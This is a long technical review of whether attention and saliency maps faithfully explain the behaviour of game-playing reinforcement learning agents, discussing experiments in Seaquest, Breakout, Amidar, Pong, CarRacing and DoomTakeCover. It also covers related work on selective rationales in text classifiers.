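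A mask from another frame would be closer to the network's usual input than an inverted mask, because it has the brightness and shapes of a mask the agent produced. Testers could pick a frame in which the submarine is in the same place but the fish is somewhere else. If the agent's action didn't change when they swapped in that mask, the action probably wouldn't depend on whether the mask lines up with the fish.

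Small changes to the mask stay even closer to what the network processed in training. Lowering the mask over the fish from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the total at 0.825, while the same change over the submarine lowers it to 0.725, so the submarine is the object that matters. But small changes can miss an object whose effect appears only past some threshold, or one that another object could replace.

The most demanding control is the one Jain and Wallace used on text classifiers, a search for very different attention that leaves the output almost the same. For a mask, the search would be

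$$\max_{\tilde M}\ \lVert \tilde M - M \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\pi(\tilde M), \pi(M)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\pi(M)$ stands for the action probabilities with mask $M$ and every entry of $\tilde M$ lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the search could turn the fish completely dark without affecting the action, which would refute the explanation that the submarine turned because of the fish. Testers would have to interpret the result carefully, though. Mask values don't compete for a fixed total, so the search could change them freely wherever the features are close to zero. A large difference over empty water would mean nothing, and only differences over objects should count.

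No published study seems to have run this search on the built-in attention of a reinforcement learning agent. The closest work is by Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a separate network to produce a mask over the pixels of the input image. They first trained an agent and froze it, then trained the mask to satisfy two conditions:

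$$\pi(m \odot s) \approx \pi(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert m \rVert_1 \ \text{as small as possible}$$

Here $s$ is the image, $m$ is the mask, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The agent should act as before while seeing as little of the image as possible. Shi and colleagues applied this method to Atari games and the Duckietown driving simulator.

If the agent's action stays the same, the visible pixels are enough to produce it. But the search is designed to find a small mask, not one that differs from an existing explanation, so it can't show whether other pixels would have worked equally well. Because the mask comes from outside the agent, even a perfect mask would not show that the agent's own attention map is faithful.

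### The added fish and the full oxygen gauge

Like Mott and colleagues, Itaya and colleagues edited the screen in Seaquest. After the agent destroyed a fish, they pasted a fish back into the image. Both masks covered it from the next frame on. The submarine was moving right in that frame and attacked the fish in the following one. As with the DeepMind agent's fish, the reaction doesn't show that the bright part of the mask carried the information.

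The second edit is more revealing. The submarine has to surface to refill its oxygen, and the game ends if the oxygen runs out. In ordinary play, the policy mask covered the oxygen gauge when it was low and the submarine rose, and once the gauge was full, the mask over it went dark. Itaya and colleagues pasted a full gauge into the image before the submarine had refilled. This is what they describe in the four frames that followed:

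| Frames after the edit | Policy mask over the gauge | Value mask over the gauge | Submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Dark | Does not cover all of it | Rises |
| Third and fourth | Dark | Covers all of it | Descends |

They conclude that the gauge strongly influences the agent's behaviour and that the policy mask shows the area contributing to the current action. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if the full gauge made the submarine turn back, the policy mask was dark over the object that caused the turn.

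The network computes the mask from the image, so a dark patch can be a response to what is there. Suppose a low gauge makes the mask 1 at the gauge's location and adds 2 to the score for "up", while "down" has a score of 1. A full gauge makes the mask 0, so "up" loses those 2 points and the submarine descends. The full gauge caused the descent, but someone looking at the policy mask would see nothing at the gauge. The ConvLSTM's memory might also have carried the information, which would help explain why the submarine kept rising for two frames.

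A replay from the same moment with the true gauge would make the result easier to judge. A rising submarine would normally refill at the surface and then descend, so some of what Itaya and colleagues saw might have happened without the edit. They also show only one sequence for each edit.

### Other Atari agents with attention

The same group's later papers focus more on how the maps look than on whether they are faithful. *Action Q-Transformer* (Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that computes a separate attention map for each possible action. In one Breakout frame, the maps for "left" and "right" were bright on the corresponding sides of the paddle. Such maps could help explain why an agent chose one action over another, but the paper's evidence is limited to scores and example frames, with no inversion or swap test.

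*Mask-Attention A3C* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2024) adds a training loss that discourages the mask from covering regions that don't affect the agent's decisions. This addresses the problem of the irrelevant fish in the example above. The paper also tests the method on a robot manipulation task and reports a survey in which people predicted the agent's behaviour. The survey measures how useful the maps are to people rather than how faithful they are.

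Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, also multiplied an agent's features by a mask, but their mask values could be any positive number. Scaling the values to sum to one, as in softmax, lowered the mean score in five of six games, although the scores varied widely. Their main design played about as well as a standard network but gave coarse maps, while a second design gave sharper maps but mostly lower scores.

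They compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. No design clearly matched human gaze best. On one measure, where 0 is chance, the design with the sharper maps averaged −0.136 in Ms. Pac-Man and −0.230 in Space Invaders. A faithful map could still match human gaze badly, because an agent may play well using parts of the screen that people ignore.

Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, used attention for something other than screen locations. A Q-network predicts the future reward for each action. Theirs gives each action 20 learned keys, and each key has a fixed reward $v_i$ between about −25 and 25. The network compares the current screen with the keys, and the softmax weights $w_i$ give the prediction:

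$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s,a)\, v_i$$

If "right" has a weight of 0.8 on a key worth 25 and 0.2 on a key worth −25, its predicted reward is 15. Because the values are known numbers, this attention map accounts for the whole prediction, unlike an ordinary one. But it shows only what the agent expects, not which part of the screen led to that expectation.

To find out what the keys represented, Annasamy and Sycara trained the network to turn its internal vectors back into images. The images made from the Ms. Pac-Man keys showed yellow blobs in many places, which suggested that the agent had memorised positions of Pac-Man. They tested this by choosing actions according to how closely the current screen resembled these images. The choices matched the agent's at most 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine actions, so the images captured only a small part of what the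 agent had learned.

Changes to the game gave clearer evidence of memorisation. When Annasamy and Sycara put an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, the agent ignored it and continued along the route, and its attention weights indicated great confidence. When they turned a triangular formation of enemies upside down in Space Invaders, the agent still shot from the left, as usual, and failed to clear them.

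## Changing the game to test explanations in Breakout and Amidar

Annasamy and Sycara were unusual in testing their explanations by changing the game. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited work on heat maps for game-playing agents, and found 11 that used the maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, and only three came with more direct evidence. Two were Annasamy and Sycara's claims about the extra pellet and the upside-down enemies. The third came from researchers who suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned when to surface for oxygen. They watched more games and found that the agent mostly died of suffocation.

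The table sorts the claims by type of map. For object saliency, researchers paint over a whole object with the background colour and measure the change in output.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with more direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation saliency (such as blurring) | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object saliency | 5 | 4 | 2 |
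| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Mott and colleagues made five of the nine attention claims, including those about tripwires and scanning corridors, and Nikulin and colleagues made the other four. The survey did not count the fish test in Seaquest as evidence for any of the nine.

Some claims were too vague to test. One paper said of a Seaquest agent that a diver was "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. They also suspect that researchers project their own understanding of a game onto the map. A person playing Breakout sees a ball, a paddle and a wall of bricks, and aims for gaps in the wall, so they may naturally assume that a bright patch on a gap means the agent is aiming there too.

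Nikulin and colleagues' claims about Breakout show how much room for interpretation attention maps leave. Good players clear a narrow tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks and scores quickly. One of their agents attended to the end of the tunnel as soon as it was complete, and they suggested that the agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. Another agent kept attending to the upper part of the screen after the ball had moved away. They speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and just hit the ball wherever it had already broken through. A bright patch on a gap in the wall is compatible with both explanations.

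### Turning a heat map into a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in the form "certain objects are bright on the map, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which produces a particular behaviour". For Breakout, the claim becomes "the bricks are bright, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly complete tunnel, which makes it move the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel". From a claim in this form, a tester can tell what to change and what should happen next.

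The tester should then change the game itself rather than the picture of it. A game keeps a record of its state, such as the position of the ball and which bricks remain, and draws each frame from that record. Saliency methods alter the frame after the game has drawn it. Greydanus and colleagues' method, for example, mixes the frame $I$ with a blurred copy $A$:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

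The mask $M$ is close to 1 at the centre of the chosen patch and fades to 0 around it, so only that patch is blurred. Greydanus and colleagues preferred this to covering the patch with a grey square, which would add new edges and colours to the frame. If the patch contains the ball, blurring gives the policy less precise information about the ball's position. But it doesn't move the ball, and it produces a frame that the game would never draw.

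Blurring can therefore show whether the details in a patch affect the output at that moment, but not whether the agent would respond sensibly if the ball or the tunnel were somewhere else. To test this, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state directly.

Editing the game state can change more than the tester intends. Moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy, so the edit doesn't isolate the effect of position. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and recommend changes that preserve the concept being studied. For instance, a mirror image of the brick wall still contains a tunnel.

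### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues started from a Breakout frame in which the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. They mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. In another test, they slid the bricks sideways a few pixels at a time. They expected that if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel would stay about equally bright wherever it was.

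The brightness changed with the tunnel's location, decreasing when the bricks moved left and increasing when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left did not restore the original pattern. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the popular explanation, that agents learn to aim at tunnels, does not hold for all possible tunnels.

This is good evidence that the original map didn't reveal a general concept of a tunnel. However, Atrey and colleagues measured only the map, not where the agent aimed the ball. The agent might still have aimed at a tunnel that was dark on the map. For example, if the ball was already heading there, blurring the tunnel might not have changed the agent's next move. A test of the whole claim would also count how often the ball reached the tunnel when the tunnel was in different places.

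A bright tunnel may also be unrelated to aiming. In Greydanus and colleagues' Breakout agent, the tunnel lit up in the saliency map for the value estimate and stayed bright for about 70 frames. The agent may have been predicting the points that a finished tunnel would bring, regardless of how it moved the paddle.

### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player must travel along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps nearly always highlighted the player, but they often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. Since the game is deterministic, Atrey and colleagues thought the agent might be using the score to track its position along a memorised route.

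They changed the score in four ways and recorded the reward and the brightness over the score for the first 1,000 time steps, averaged over 50 samples. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness followed almost the same course as in normal play.

The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in brightness for each type of saliency map.

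| Change to the displayed score | Object | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random number every 5–20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed throughout the game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues concentrate on object saliency, where the correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The highest accounts for about 7.5% of the variation. They write that only one of these four correlations is statistically significant, but their results show that three are, with the fixed score as the exception. The relationship is therefore weak rather than absent. Part of it may come from their setting the saliency to zero for the rest of the 1,000 steps once an agent had died.

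They conclude that the maps do not determine the behaviour, because similar maps accompanied very different results. This is right, but the maps also correctly indicated an important dependence on the displayed score, which few people would have guessed. Changing the score did change how well the agent played. However, nobody could have read from the maps how the agent used the score or what it would do when the score was wrong.

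The results also don't confirm that the agent memorised a route. A score that starts at 3,000 and counts down never occurs in a normal game, so the agent may have played badly because the number was unfamiliar. Letting the game draw the frame avoids strange blurs, but the situation can still be unfamiliar. To test the route explanation, Atrey and colleagues could have given the agent a score from a different point in a normal game and checked whether it made the turns that belonged to that point.

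### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues thought enemies looked brighter in the same maps when they were near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. They first measured each enemy's brightness and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies nearer and farther and measured again. In the table, a negative correlation means that nearer enemies were brighter.

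| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, ordinary play | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for about −0.03, which would match the p-value of 0.35 that Atrey and colleagues report with it.)

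With object saliency, distance had no consistent relationship to the maps in ordinary play and almost no relationship when the researchers moved the enemies. They conclude that the impression was mistaken and that distance had no substantial effect.

The results for the perturbation maps were slightly different. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near the agent, so a viewer would have noticed a real pattern. Moving the enemies mostly failed to reproduce it, which suggests that something else caused both the closeness and the brightness. For example, enemies might often come close at junctions, where the agent has to choose a direction and blurring anything nearby could change its choice.

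But moving enemy 1 nearer did make it slightly brighter, a statistically significant result (p = 0.01). Atrey and colleagues moved an enemy only when it was already bright, and enemy 1 was bright most often, so it provided the most data. They may have had too little data to detect a small effect for the other four. As in Breakout, they measured the brightness of the map but did not check whether the agent avoided the enemies.

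### How far the results apply to attention maps

These agents were all ordinary convolutional networks without memory or a built-in attention mechanism, and all the maps were gradient, perturbation or object saliency maps. The experiments therefore don't test whether learned attention weights are faithful. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. This conclusion applies to attention maps only where the same reasoning holds.

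It does hold for the Amidar score. An attention map leaves out the value vectors, so the behaviour can change completely while the map stays the same. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.8 to the displayed score and 0.2 to the player, and goes up if the weighted sum is positive and down if it is negative. In normal play the values are 1 for the score and 0.5 for the player:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

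Now a tester resets the score, which changes its value to −1 but leaves its key alone, because the key encodes only that there is a number there:

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.7$$

The agent turns around, yet the attention map is identical in both cases. The map correctly shows a large weight on the score, but no one could have predicted the turn from it.

The criticism of untested claims also applies to attention, since it concerns how people infer a strategy from a bright patch. The recommended form for claims applies too, but Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes to the game would work badly on agents with memory, and most of the Atari agents with attention have memory. A tester would do better to make one change, record the response, and start again from a saved copy of the game and the agent's memory.

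The Breakout result is less likely to hold for the DeepMind agent. The layers after the convolutions in an ordinary convolutional agent have separate weights for each location, so the agent can easily treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right. The DeepMind agent computes its keys with the same filters everywhere on the screen, so a head that searched mostly for "what" rather than "where" might follow a tunnel to its new location. That would show only that the head could find tunnels, and the tester would still have to check where the agent aimed.

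The particular correlations don't carry over either, since they differed even among the three saliency methods. For the Amidar score, they were negative for perturbation saliency and positive for gradients.

Attention maps avoid the strange frames that blurring creates, but reading out the weights doesn't measure an effect on the agent's output, as blurring does. Attention maps therefore need to be tested by changing the game scene even more than blur-based maps do.

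### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Later work on Pong is a clearer case of a sensible-looking saliency map that would mislead someone checking an agent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained ordinary convolutional agents that scored highly at the game. Their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent couldn't catch the ball.

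The built-in opponent always follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is a good indicator of the ball's height. The agent had learned to position its own paddle using the opponent's. *HackAtari* (2024) notes that the map would lead an observer to think the agent had understood the game.

The agent could have played badly just because an invisible opponent is unfamiliar. A second change addresses this objection fairly well. The opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its position no longer indicates where the ball is going. The agent's performance still dropped, even though each frame looks much like ordinary Pong.

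Delfosse and colleagues found the problem with a different type of agent. It lists the objects on the screen, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and then chooses an action with a decision tree. A person can read the tree to see which distances it uses. When the researchers removed the opponent's position from the distances available to the agent, it learned to rely on the ball instead.

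Greydanus and colleagues claimed that their Pong agent was exploiting a predictable opponent, which Atrey and colleagues counted as untested. Delfosse and colleagues' experiment makes the claim more believable, although it involved other agents. The agents in both studies may have depended on how the opponent behaved, even though their maps looked nothing alike.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, most of them easier than the original games. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the easier version all the cars have stopped. Every type of agent they tested did significantly worse overall on the variations. In a separate study, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the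 original and a variation, and they adapted far better than the agents.

Delfosse and colleagues found such a shortcut by reading a decision tree, so Blüml and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that only changing the environment can expose shortcuts explicitly. A lower score in a changed game shows only that the agent depended on something that changed. To identify what that was, testers need to change one thing at a time, as with the opponent in Pong.

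### Heat maps and people checking agents

A saliency map that falls short as an explanation might still help people notice that something is wrong. Greydanus and colleagues tested this by training agents to copy an expert agent while giving them a shortcut, a few "hint pixels" at the top of each game frame that encoded the expert's move. Control agents received random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. All the agents played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two types apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

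They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each type playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent using the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% also correctly said that the other agent mainly used the hint pixels. This is encouraging, but the number of correct answers rose only from 11 to 18. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the agents again.

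The planted shortcut was also easy to spot, because the hint pixels had no role in the game and anyone who saw them light up had reason to suspect a problem. But a good player might well watch the opponent's paddle in Pong, so a bright patch there wouldn't look suspicious. A heat map seems more useful for catching an agent that relies on something that obviously shouldn't matter than one that relies on a reasonable-looking object in the wrong way.

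Greydanus and colleagues also used maps to investigate agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents had maps that were dark on the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the rewards, where they noticed that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The maps helped them decide where to look next, but the likely explanation came from the rewards.

A larger study, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, found less benefit. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. They showed 133 people short video clips of the agents and asked them to describe each agent's strategy, pick the objects most important to it, and choose which of two agents they would want to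 play on their behalf.

Huber and colleagues showed some people clips from randomly sampled moments and showed others clips that an algorithm had selected because the choice of action made a large difference to the agent's predicted reward. Half of each group also saw saliency maps on the clips.

People who saw the selected clips were significantly better at identifying the important objects, while adding saliency maps made no statistically significant difference on any task. There were hints that the maps helped, since people described strategies best when they had both the selected clips and the maps, and the maps seemed to help people who saw random clips choose the better agent.

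Many participants apparently didn't use the maps. One said the highlighting was neither useful nor relevant, and another didn't know whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or to focus on a small area. That uncertainty seems reasonable, because highlighting a ghost doesn't show whether the agent is chasing it or running away, whereas highlighting a dog explains the label "dog" fairly directly.

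The maps helped people notice that the agents relied on Pac-Man's position, whereas the selected clips were better at conveying goals such as eating power pills. This fits the distinction between the inputs an agent depends on and the goal it pursues. Neither study tested built-in attention or measured faithfulness directly, although Greydanus and colleagues at least knew which pixels they had given their agents a reason to use.

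### Saliency profiles during training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures what an agent relies on throughout training, whereas people usually look at a few frames from a fully trained agent. Its "attention" is a set of saliency scores, which the researchers calculate mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and check with gradient and perturbation methods.

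LRP starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that fed into it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in one layer and $q_{ij}$ is the contribution that neuron $i$ in the layer before made to it. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. When the calculation reaches the screen, the researchers add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object and average over a fixed set of frames. The result is a profile that might give 60% to the bricks and 20% to the ball. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the profile during training must come from the network.

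The strongest result comes from Breakout. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, while those trained with A2C and PPO had about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall above, which had little relevance for any agent, had no measurable effect.

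The profile therefore distinguished fragile agents from robust ones, which scores in the normal game could not do because QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO. But the comparison is mostly between two families of algorithms, and other differences between them could affect how they respond to new colours. The evidence would be more convincing if, among agents trained with the same algorithm, those with more relevance on the bricks also lost more points.

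The study's evidence about unintended strategies comes from Pong with a second ball. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) had introduced the experiment a year earlier. In one version, the second ball was a distraction that earned nothing. In another, the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost a point for missing it. In agents trained with the distraction, most of the relevance was on the useful ball, but the agents never learned to ignore the other one entirely.

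To see whether this affected behaviour, Beylier and colleagues set up 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for it to hit both. Agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance in their profile. Those trained with the distraction still sometimes went for the worthless ball, which was consistent with their profiles. In the later study, swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences, so they weren't simply choosing by colour.

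This uses a proper test of behaviour to connect the profiles with a reward-driven strategy that the designers didn't intend. But the rewards shaped both the profile and the behaviour, so the two could match across versions of the game even if the profile added little about any individual agent. The test also doesn't explain why the agents kept chasing a ball that earned nothing.

The last experiment used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, which had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. In the agents' profiles, the sense of the arm's position had more relevance than vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved by 10 cm at random. The buttons had significantly more relevance for these agents (p = 0.009), but their average score was far lower, at −4.5 compared with 76.4.

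According to the study, profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the features they highlight. The comparison shows that changing the training environment changes the profile, which is consistent with the agents having memorised the button positions but does not confirm it. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed buttons and see whether the arm still reached for the old positions.

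## A driving-game agent that acts only on the patches it selects

The Atari agents with built-in attention use soft attention, which gives every location some weight, so even a dark area of the attention map can affect the action. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built an agent that uses hard attention, also called hard selection. It ranks small patches of the image, keeps only the top ten and chooses its action from their positions alone.

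The agent was tested on two standard reinforcement learning tasks. In CarRacing, it steers, accelerates and brakes a car, seen from above, on a randomly generated track. It loses 0.1 points at each step and gains 1000/n points for each track tile it visits, where n is the total number of tiles. In DoomTakeCover, it moves left or right to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and gains a point for every step it survives.

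### One frame through the agent

The agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels across it in steps of four pixels. The window fits in 23 positions in each direction, which gives 529 overlapping patches of 147 colour values each.

Let $X$ be a matrix with one patch in each row. Two learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_q$, turn every patch into a key and a query of four numbers each, and the agent compares all the keys with all the queries:

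$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^\top}{\sqrt{147}}\right)$$

Softmax applies to each row separately, so each row adds up to 1. Tang and colleagues describe a row as a single vote that one patch divides among all the patches, including itself. The importance of patch $j$ is the total it receives:

$$s_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$$

The agent keeps the ten patches with the highest totals and passes the coordinates of their centres to its controller, an LSTM with 16 units. The controller therefore receives 20 numbers from an image of 27,648 values. The agent's attention uses no value vectors, which an attention map would leave out, and the agent has no value estimate that could be confused with its policy.

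The agent has 3,667 learned parameters, 1,184 for attention and 2,483 for the controller, compared with 445,955 for an agent trained with PPO, a common gradient-based algorithm. Gradients don't help much with hard selection, because a tiny change in the votes usually leaves the same ten patches selected. Tang and colleagues instead evolved the agent with CMA-ES, an algorithm that repeatedly samples 256 candidate sets of parameters, tests each one over several games, and shifts the next samples towards those that scored best.

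### Normal and altered scenes

The agent averaged 914 in CarRacing, which researchers consider solved above 900, and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, which they consider solved above 750. In CarRacing, the selected patches lay mostly along the edge of the road and moved to a turn before the car changed direction. In DoomTakeCover, they covered fireballs, monsters and, near the corners of the room, the walls.

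Tang and colleagues then altered the scenes without retraining the agent. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations over 100 games. They compared their agent with a world-model agent, which learns to compress and reconstruct frames, then plays using the compressed version.

| Scene | Patch-selecting agent | World-model agent | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 ± 15 | 901 ± 37 | 865 ± 159 |
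| Road and grass colours changed | 866 ± 112 | 655 ± 353 | 505 ± 464 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 ± 35 | 166 ± 137 | 615 ± 217 |
| Red blob added | 898 ± 53 | 446 ± 299 | 855 ± 172 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 ± 589 | 959 ± 564 | – |
| Higher walls | 934 ± 560 | 243 ± 104 | – |
| Different floor | 1,120 ± 613 | 218 ± 69 | – |
| Floating text added | 1,035 ± 627 | 240 ± 63 | – |

The patch-selecting agent coped far better than the world-model agent. This partly supports the maps, which suggested that the agent ignored plain grass and floor. But the higher walls, a change to the background, lowered its score by 191 points. That is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so the drop is probably real. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose alterations that suit an attention-based agent and did not change the properties of the objects that matter.

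More drastic changes defeated it. When they added a fake lane beside the road, the patches moved to the fake lane and the car crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with a video of a cat, the patches moved to the cat's white belly. With random noise as the background, the agent selected only noise and scored −58. (A car that visits no tiles in 1,000 steps scores −100.)

A new agent, evolved from scratch in the noisy scene, averaged 577, although its patches still covered only noise and never the road. According to the web version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, the controller appears to have learned to avoid the selected locations. Agents that kept five patches averaged 452 and those that kept twenty averaged 660, which fits this explanation because more patches would outline the road more completely.

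The controller located the road from the positions of the noise, although someone looking at this agent's map would conclude that it wasn't using the road at all.

### What hard selection guarantees

The idea that selection makes an explanation faithful also appears in work on text classifiers. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) discusses models in which one component selects some of the words and another predicts from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg note in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that researchers accept the selected words as a faithful explanation if those words were provably the predictor's only input.

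By that standard, Tang and colleagues' map is faithful. The controller receives nothing directly from an unselected patch, however large the numbers in it. The agent also has no convolutional layers before the selection, so each highlighted square marks the pixels that the agent scored, unlike a bright cell on the DeepMind agent's map.

However, unselected patches still help decide which patches the agent selects. Every patch casts one vote, so the 519 unselected patches cast 98% of the votes. In this example with three patches, the agent keeps only the one with the most votes:

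| Voting patch | Vote for A | Vote for B | Vote for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The agent selects B. If a change of colour at C changes its votes to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the votes from A and B stay the same, the totals for A, B and C become 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and the agent selects A instead. The controller then receives a different position and may steer differently because of C, which is dark on both maps. A single patch among 529 has little influence, but a stretch of grass can contain hundreds of patches.

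The map is also easy to overinterpret because it shows the contents of the selected patches, while the controller receives only their coordinates. A viewer who sees a fireball in a highlighted square will naturally assume that the agent is reacting to a fireball, but the controller would receive the same coordinates if that square were selected with something else in it.

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) explain why positions can be enough for the controller. The attention module and the controller evolve together, so if the module always selects the same kind of thing, the controller doesn't need to know what it is. If the module selects different kinds, the controller can tell them apart only if each kind keeps to its own part of the screen or place in the ranking. This explains the failures with the cat and the noise well, since the controller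 probably treated the new positions as edges of the road.

### Inputs the controller receives but may not use

Pinto and Tavares also give a reason to doubt the obvious explanation of how the Doom agent survives. Their own agent, which has 1,406 parameters, divides the image into connected regions of similar colour and passes the position of only one region to the controller. In DoomTakeCover it ignored the fireballs, tracked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side. Constant movement is a good defence because the monsters aim at the agent's current position.

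This agent averaged 931. Tang and colleagues' agent averaged 959 when Pinto and Tavares evolved it again with less computation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the controller in Tang and colleagues' agent may also rely on rhythmic movement and ignore the fireballs' coordinates. If so, the highlighted fireballs show what the controller received but don't explain why the agent moved. However, similar scores are weak evidence that two agents use the same strategy. Researchers could test this directly by giving the controller fireball coordinates from a different game, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether its moves changed. Even then, the current patches might not fully explain a move, because the controller also has memory.

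Experiments in Pong give clearer evidence that two agents can receive the same objects and use them differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained some agents on images with everything except the objects masked out, and others on a list of the objects' positions and other properties. Both types reached the maximum score of 21. When the researchers repeated Delfosse and colleagues' test, in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball, the agents with masked images still scored 20, while those with the list scored −21, the worst possible result. A map of the selected objects would have shown the ball and both paddles for both types of agent.

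### Decisions hidden in the selection

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more fundamental objection to text classifiers of this kind. The component that selects words could make the decision itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of words. In a simple example from *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), the selector picks the first word of a text if it classifies the text as positive and the first two words if it classifies it as negative, so the predictor only has to count the words. The selected words would be the predictor's only input, but they would not explain why the text was classified as positive or negative.

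To see whether selections could carry such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict a model's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without the words themselves. For one type of model on IMDB reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model's own predictor uses the pattern. The controller in Tang and colleagues' agent has to use the pattern, because that is its only input.

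*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) recommends training the predictor separately, so that it and the selector can't develop a private code. Tang and colleagues evolved their two components together. But their design limits what the attention module could encode, because the module has no information about where each patch is. If two patches swapped positions, each would keep its vote total, so the module can't signal "steer left" just by picking patches on the left. It could still send a signal by changing which kind of object it selects.

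### The price compared with soft attention

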